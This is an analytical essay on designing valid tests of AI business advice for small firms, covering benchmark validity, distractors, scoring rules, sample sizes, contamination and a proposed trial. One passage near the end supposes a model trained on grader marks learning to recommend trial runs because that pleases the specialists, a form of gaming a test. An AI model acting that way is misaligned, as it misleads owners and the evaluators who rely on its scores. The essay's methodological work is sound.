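These experiments measure how much people rely on wrong advice, not how often AI advice is wrong. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5, often answered the same questions correctly, although they all failed on the hardest one. Relying on an adviser that is usually right can improve people's answers, and someone who copied every answer would beat the unaided group's 27.5% if the AI was right more often than that. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether people decline to answer more often when they have a reliable adviser.

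The questions also had known answers, so they tested knowledge more than judgement. For the owner of the lighting firm, the equivalent of "I don't know" would be postponing the launch to run a trial. If a confident recommendation makes that option less attractive, she could lose $100,000 on a product that a trial would have shown to be a failure. Stakes so much higher than 10 cents might make her more careful, but we can't tell from the experiments by how much.

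### Old models, short trials and cost

By the time a trial appears in a journal, its models are usually out of date. Choukhmane and colleagues partly avoided this problem by saving the respondents' requests, which they could then give to newer models. GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3 Flash gave similar advice, with most of the same faults. Bean and colleagues' trial is harder to update, because a newer model might ask different questions and nobody knows how the participants would have answered them. Language models could play the participants, but the simulated participants in the original study were a poor substitute for the human ones.

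Short trials also miss gradual changes in people's own judgement. MIT News describes a study in which people who relied on AI to check news stories became 15% worse at spotting false ones without it. The study lasted a month and used only about 50 news items, according to MIT School of Architecture and Planning's *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, so it is limited evidence about the long run. If the same thing happens with business advice, an owner could make better decisions in the first few months but become less able to notice bad advice later.

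Studies with written cases can be fairly cheap. Bean and colleagues paid 1,298 participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900, not counting the researchers' time. Trials with real businesses need many more participants to measure small effects. If profits vary as much as in the earlier example, a trial would need about 6,300 businesses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% average gain. In total, that is nearly 20 times as many as took part in Kenya, though good records of each firm's earlier profits would reduce the number needed. Finding out which kinds of owner gain and which lose would require even more businesses.

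## What would a sound test of judgement need?

Trials with real firms are slow and expensive, so most people choosing an AI adviser will have to rely on tests that score what it writes. Such a score is useful to the owner of the lighting firm only if the test measures what it claims to (construct validity). For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark was valid, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who coded the same paper often disagreed (a chance-corrected agreement of 0.52).

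The review ends with eight recommendations for all kinds of benchmarks, and Allen and McDonald end their study of Back Bay Battery with guidance for strategy benchmarks. A test of advice needs most of what they recommend and a few other things.

### A definition of what the test measures

In the review, 78.2% of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and a definition of judgement would be too. Bean and colleagues advise test designers to state a precise definition, say what it leaves out and measure its parts separately. For advice to small firms, the parts might be how often the adviser recommends a defensible course of action, how accurate its probabilities are, and how often it finds an important fact the owner left out. Designers could check the definition by asking outsiders to sort sample cases into those it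 covers and those it doesn't, and if the outsiders disagree, the definition is too vague.

A definition also shows what shouldn't affect the score. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which models rated critiques from the LMCA dataset. With a limit of 1,024 tokens per response, almost all of the Gemma models' responses were complete, but most of Qwen 3.8 27B's were cut off mid-reasoning. Incomplete responses didn't count, so Qwen's score would have covered only the critiques it could rate briefly. The researchers raised the limit to 4,096 tokens for the Qwen models and repeated the test on a smaller set. Any test with a length limit or a strict format needs a similar check.

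### Keeping persuasion out of the marks

Readers often approve wrong answers that are well written, so the answer key must not depend on how convincing an answer is. It can be based on outcomes, calculations, or facts that the writers of a case know and a grader can look up. If experts do the marking, they should study the documents and write down their own recommendation before they read anyone else's. To check the marking, an editor can make some answers more fluent and others less fluent without changing the advice, and the marks should stay about the same.

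A second safeguard is the distractor, a wrong answer written to look as good as the right one. A matched distractor has the same length, layout and tone as the right answer, and about as many specific claims. Without matching, a grader can often pick the right answer by its appearance. In the LMCA dataset, two critiques of the argument about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs open with the same sentence, but the sound one is 95 words long and the mistaken one is 28. A grader who always preferred the longer critique would get this pair right without following either argument. Designers can test the matching by showing people and models each pair of answers without the case. If the answers are well matched, these graders should pick the right one only about half the time.

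Good distractors come from mistakes that people actually make. Before testing any model, Maloo recorded the errors that experts expected on each task in KWBench, and 74% of the tasks have a mandatory criterion for avoiding a particular wrong answer. In one task, a company is losing customers, and 80% of those who answered its survey complained about the price. But only 15% of customers answered, down from 80% previously. A distractor could recommend a price cut, while the sound answer explains that the survey can't show why most customers left. Both could be written with the same confidence and detail.

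### Problems, questions and doubts

A test of advice should include problems that the request doesn't mention, because owners often don't know what their problem is. Hiding these problems is harder than it seems. While preparing KWBench, Maloo found files that gave the answer away, such as a contract summary that called some terms "Surprisingly loose". He replaced such comments with the raw terms and rewrote facts that stood out because of their wording or position.

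The test also needs cases in which nothing is wrong. In every KWBench task, the obvious reading of the request leads to the wrong analysis, so a model that always suspected a trap would have an advantage. But that model could give bad advice to an owner whose buyer has set a short deadline only because he is about to go on holiday.

To test whether an adviser asks for missing facts, designers can have a client reveal some facts only in reply to a relevant question. In Back Bay Battery, a program gave the models all the information at once. Allen and McDonald suggest that future benchmarks let models decide what information to seek and when to act. A small penalty for each question would discourage models from asking too many.

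Declining to answer needs its own place in the scoring. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and declining scores 0. An adviser who has a probability p of being right expects p − (1 − p)k points from answering, so it should answer only if p is above

k / (1 + k).

If a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and declining scores 0, an adviser should answer only when more than 75% sure. An adviser who is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it should say that the facts don't settle the question. Designers should tell every participant the rule in advance. They should also include enough questions that the facts do settle, so that an adviser who always declines scores poorly. Where a question has an outcome, it is better to ask for a probability and score it by the Brier rule, because the probability records how much doubt the adviser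 had.

A test should penalise dangerous errors more than harmless ones, through either a mandatory criterion or a larger k. But a very large penalty distorts advice. If wrongly recommending a launch lost 20 points, an adviser would recommend one only when it was more than 95% sure, and the owner would miss many good bets that her firm could afford. The penalty should therefore reflect what the client stands to lose. Designers should also report the number of dangerous errors separately, with its uncertainty, because an adviser who makes none in 200 cases could still have a true rate of about 1.5%.

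### How many decisions it takes

Suppose an adviser is right 60% of the time on yes-or-no decisions, and a tester wants to distinguish it from a coin toss. The tester accepts a 5% risk of mistaking a coin toss for something better or worse, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the adviser's skill. The number of independent decisions required is

((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5))² ≈ 194.

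The adviser would then need at least 111 right answers to pass. The number depends heavily on the size of the advantage:

| Adviser's accuracy | Decisions needed to tell it from a coin toss |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |

Comparing two advisers takes more questions. If one is right 60% of the time and the other 65%, and they answer different questions, each must answer about 1,470 for the test to detect the difference reliably.

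An owner who made one strategic decision a year would need almost two centuries to make 194, so no single client can tell from her own results whether an adviser is slightly better than chance. Someone would have to combine the results of many firms.

Even then, the decisions must be independent. If 194 bicycle-light firms launched products in the same year, one wet spring could hurt them all. With a correlation of only 0.05 between any two firms' results, the 194 launches would carry about as much information as 18 independent ones. If the firms were instead spread over many trades, with ten in each and the same correlation only within trades, about 280 would be enough to match 194 independent ones.

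Asking a model about one launch a hundred times doesn't add independent decisions either. In Csaszar and colleagues' Kickstarter tournament, each model made 870 comparisons among only 30 projects. With so few projects, a rough 95% confidence interval for the best model's rank correlation of 0.74 runs from about 0.50 to 0.87.

A coin toss can also be the wrong standard. If 60% of launches fail, an adviser who always says "don't" is right 60% of the time without knowing anything about the product. The tester should compare the adviser with the best simple rule available.

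Testers can get more information from each strategic decision by splitting it into smaller forecasts, such as whether the chips will arrive on time and whether a rival will cut its price. They can also score the reasoning behind the decision, or use simulated firms. Each method answers an easier question than whether the decision was good, so testers need separate evidence that the answers to the two questions are correlated.

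### People, fresh cases and repeated runs

A score of 70% means little unless readers know how people would score on the same test. Only 32.4% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review included a human baseline. Some baselines are also weak. For example, the MBA students who played Back Bay Battery spent one to two hours on it in their own time, apparently with no grade at stake. To get a fair baseline, evaluators would need to pay people for accuracy and give them the same documents, time and tools as the models. They should test leading specialists and also the kind of adviser a small firm could afford, since that adviser is probably the owner's alternative to AI.

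The cases must also be new to the models. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, express a test item's power to distinguish between leading models as

φ(θ − c)(1 − z),

where θ is the item's difficulty, c is the ability of the leading models, and z runs from 0 to 1 as the item leaks into training data or developers tune their models to it. The function φ is highest when difficulty matches ability. An item that every model passes or every model fails doesn't help to rank them, and a fully leaked item doesn't either. The KWBench tasks that every model failed, nearly half the total, couldn't separate any two of them.

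The formula is an assumption rather than a finding, and it scores a question only by how well it helps rank models. If every current model warned that removing spyware can alert an abuser, a question testing for that warning would no longer help rank them, but it could still show that a new model omits the warning. A test of advice should keep some questions like this.

Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping current items private while publishing the procedures for writing and marking them. Allen and McDonald would disguise cases, vary their conditions at random and periodically renew the simulated markets. Designers can check for leaks by comparing scores on old and newly written items. For GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, models did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind than on the originals.

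Finally, each model should take the test several times, and the report should give the average and the spread. Maloo ran each model three times on KWBench and reported the best run. The gap between best and worst was typically 1 to 3 percentage points, so reporting the best run probably raised scores by about 0.5 to 1.5 points. The models ranked fourth to ninth had pass rates within 2.2 points of one another and could easily change places, though the effect is too small to explain Claude Opus 4.6's lead.

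Repeating a test is useful only if the model and the instructions stay the same. Companies update their chat apps without notice, so Allen and McDonald used fixed, dated versions of models where they could. The instructions should also be available. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* used its own rating prompt for LMCA because the original was unreleased, so its scores could not be compared with the published ones.

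### Does the score mean anything outside the test?

A test could meet all these requirements and still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists also look for evidence that scores agree with other measures of the same quality (convergent validity), predict real results (predictive validity) and do not merely repeat a measure of something else (discriminant validity). Bean and colleagues found that 35.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed included a comparison with similar benchmarks, and 31.2% included one with a more realistic setting.

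There is only weak evidence that tests of judgement agree with each other. Among the four models in EnterpriseBench, GPT-4.1 earned the most in the staffing simulation but had the highest costs in the Beer Game. The two best models on KWBench passed 82 different tasks between them, but both passed only 26 of these. Judgement may therefore be several abilities that don't always go together, as Kahneman and Klein found in people.

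But noise can produce the same pattern. The observed correlation between two tests is roughly the true correlation multiplied by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the tests' reliabilities, meaning how well each test's scores agree with a repeat of the same test. If both reliabilities are 0.5, two tests of the same ability will correlate at only about 0.5. Researchers should measure reliability before concluding that two tests measure different things.

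There is less evidence about real results, and much of it is discouraging. In the medical trial, models' scores on multiple-choice questions didn't predict how well their users would do. In Kenya, similar advice had opposite effects on weak and strong businesses, so no score for the advice alone could have predicted its effect. The Kickstarter tournament used real results, but it didn't follow anyone who invested on a model's recommendation.

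LMCA scores closely follow general capability, so they may add little to a measure of it. Back Bay Battery scores used to follow it too, but no longer do. Among the latest models, those with higher science scores tended to do worse on Back Bay Battery, and the link between Back Bay Battery scores and people's votes on the website LM Arena levelled off or reversed. Allen and McDonald suggest that strategy depends on different abilities from science or conversation. But their test with a stated goal suggests that the change may come partly from how models interpret an open-ended request.

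A judgement test must therefore improve predictions of something that matters, as well as give different results from a capability test. Suppose a capability test and a judgement test each have a correlation of 0.6 with how well a model's clients do. Either test alone explains 36% of the variation. If the tests have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, the two together explain only 38%, so the judgement test is hardly worth running. If their correlation is 0.3, together they explain 55%.

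### A test of advice for small firms

Suppose a research group wants to know whether two AI systems give good advice to small firms. It recruits 340 firms, ten in each of 34 trades. Like the owner with her radar light, each firm must decide within three months whether to commit at least a tenth of its cash.

A researcher interviews each owner, collects the accounts, quotes and emails, and removes the names. The researcher also lists facts that the owner knows but didn't mention. The AI systems and a paid human adviser each work on every case. They receive the owner's request and the documents, and can question a researcher who plays the owner and answers from the list. A person plays the owner because language models playing patients have been poor substitutes for real ones.

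For 100 of the cases, specialists with no time limit agree on a sound answer and write a matched distractor. The distractor for the radar light case might treat a distributor's letter of interest as a firm order but be otherwise correct. An editor puts every answer into the same format.

Three other specialists mark the answers to each case without knowing who wrote each answer. They first record their own recommendation, then decide whether each answer is defensible and whether following it could endanger the firm. In the 100 cases with a distractor, each marker sees only the sound answer or only the distractor, because comparing the two would reveal the error. At half an hour per answer, the marking takes 1,680 hours and costs $168,000 at $100 an hour.

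The distractors let the group correct for what the markers miss. If markers approve a share g of the sound answers, a share f of the distractors and a share a of a system's answers, the estimated share of that system's answers that are sound is

(a − f) / (g − f).

Suppose reviewers approve 90% of the sound answers, 30% of the distractors and 72% of the system's answers. The estimated share of the system's answers that are sound is then (72 − 30) / (90 − 30), or 70%. The true share is lower if the system's errors are harder to spot than the distractors' errors.

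Before the owners decide, each adviser also gives conditional forecasts for every option. For example, it might estimate the chance that the firm will be unable to cover a month's wages at some point in the next year if it launches the light, if it runs a trial first, and if it does neither. The group seals the forecasts and later scores those for the option the owner chose. If an owner considers two options equally good, a coin toss can decide, which makes the comparison between them fairer. With a correlation of 0.05 between firms in the same trade, 340 firms provide about as much information as 234 independent ones. Detecting 60% accuracy takes 194.

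The last part is a randomised trial in which five owners in each trade can talk to one of the AI systems before they decide, and five receive a standard business guide. The main result is the share of owners whose decision the specialists consider defensible. With 170 firms in each group, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in that share from 50% to 65%. The trial would also record profits for two years, but if the standard deviation of profits is as large as their average, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 30% or more.

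The trial could go wrong in several ways. Firms that volunteer may be better run than most. The specialists may share a mistaken belief about, say, pricing, and approve every answer that repeats it. Only the forecasts and the follow-up could reveal that mistake, and two years may be too short to judge the most strategic decisions. By then, newer models will have replaced the ones in the trial.

Many owners who receive only the guide will consult a chatbot of their own. If 30% of them do, and 20% of the owners with access to the system never use it, the measured difference will be about half as large as it would be if neither happened, and the trial will need about four times as many firms. It would also be unethical to let a dangerous recommendation reach a real owner, so someone must check the replies first, and the trial would then measure the system together with its checker.

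### One test or several?

One objection is that no test like this can measure judgement in general, because a system that advises small firms well may be poor at diplomacy or at helping someone choose a school. The tasks that KWBench's two leading models passed overlapped little, which supports this objection. So does Allen and McDonald's recommendation to use families of scenarios that cover other industries, young companies, direct competition and aims other than profit.

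The objection is a good reason not to reduce judgement to one number. But even a narrow test must meet the requirements, so a test of pricing advice still needs an independent answer key and enough cases. Bean and colleagues accept that a combined score can be useful when no single measure is adequate, provided that the component scores are also shown. The owner could then give most weight to forecasts if she already has a good accountant, or to finding unmentioned problems if she doesn't.

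Training is a more serious threat, because it can spoil even a test that was valid at first. If developers reward a model for high marks on the small-firm test, it may learn that recommending a trial run usually pleases the specialists, and recommend one even to an owner who has no time for it. Repeated use can make scores misleading even without such training. Suppose a developer tries 50 versions of a model on the same 194 cases, and each version is right 60% of the time, with mistakes independent of the others'. The best will score about 68% on average, so the developer will see an improvement that doesn't exist.

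Allen and McDonald want benchmarks to give developers a target, but using a benchmark as a target conflicts with using it as a measure. Benchmarks can serve both purposes if developers practise on one set of cases and an independent group keeps another set private. The group would also need to limit how often anyone may take the private test, and publish each set of cases when it is retired. The private cases must differ from the practice cases in more than names and numbers. For example, if trials were the right answer in most of the practice cases, they should be a waste of money in many of the private ones.

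No existing test meets all the requirements. KWBench is the strongest on unmentioned problems and serious errors, but it has no human baseline and its tasks are public. The forecasting tests have fresh questions and independent answers, but the system is told which question to answer. In the table, a dash means that nobody marks written answers, so the test doesn't need distractors.

| Requirement | Game Arena | Back Bay Battery | Kickstarter tournament | ForecastBench | LMCA | KWBench | Kenyan trial |
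|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear definition of what it measures | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Key independent of persuasion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Matched distractors | — | — | — | — | Partly | No | — |
| Problems the request doesn't mention | No | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Credit for doubt, questions or declining | No | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
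| Heavier penalty for dangerous errors | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Human baseline | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Fresh or private cases | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Enough cases and repeated runs | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
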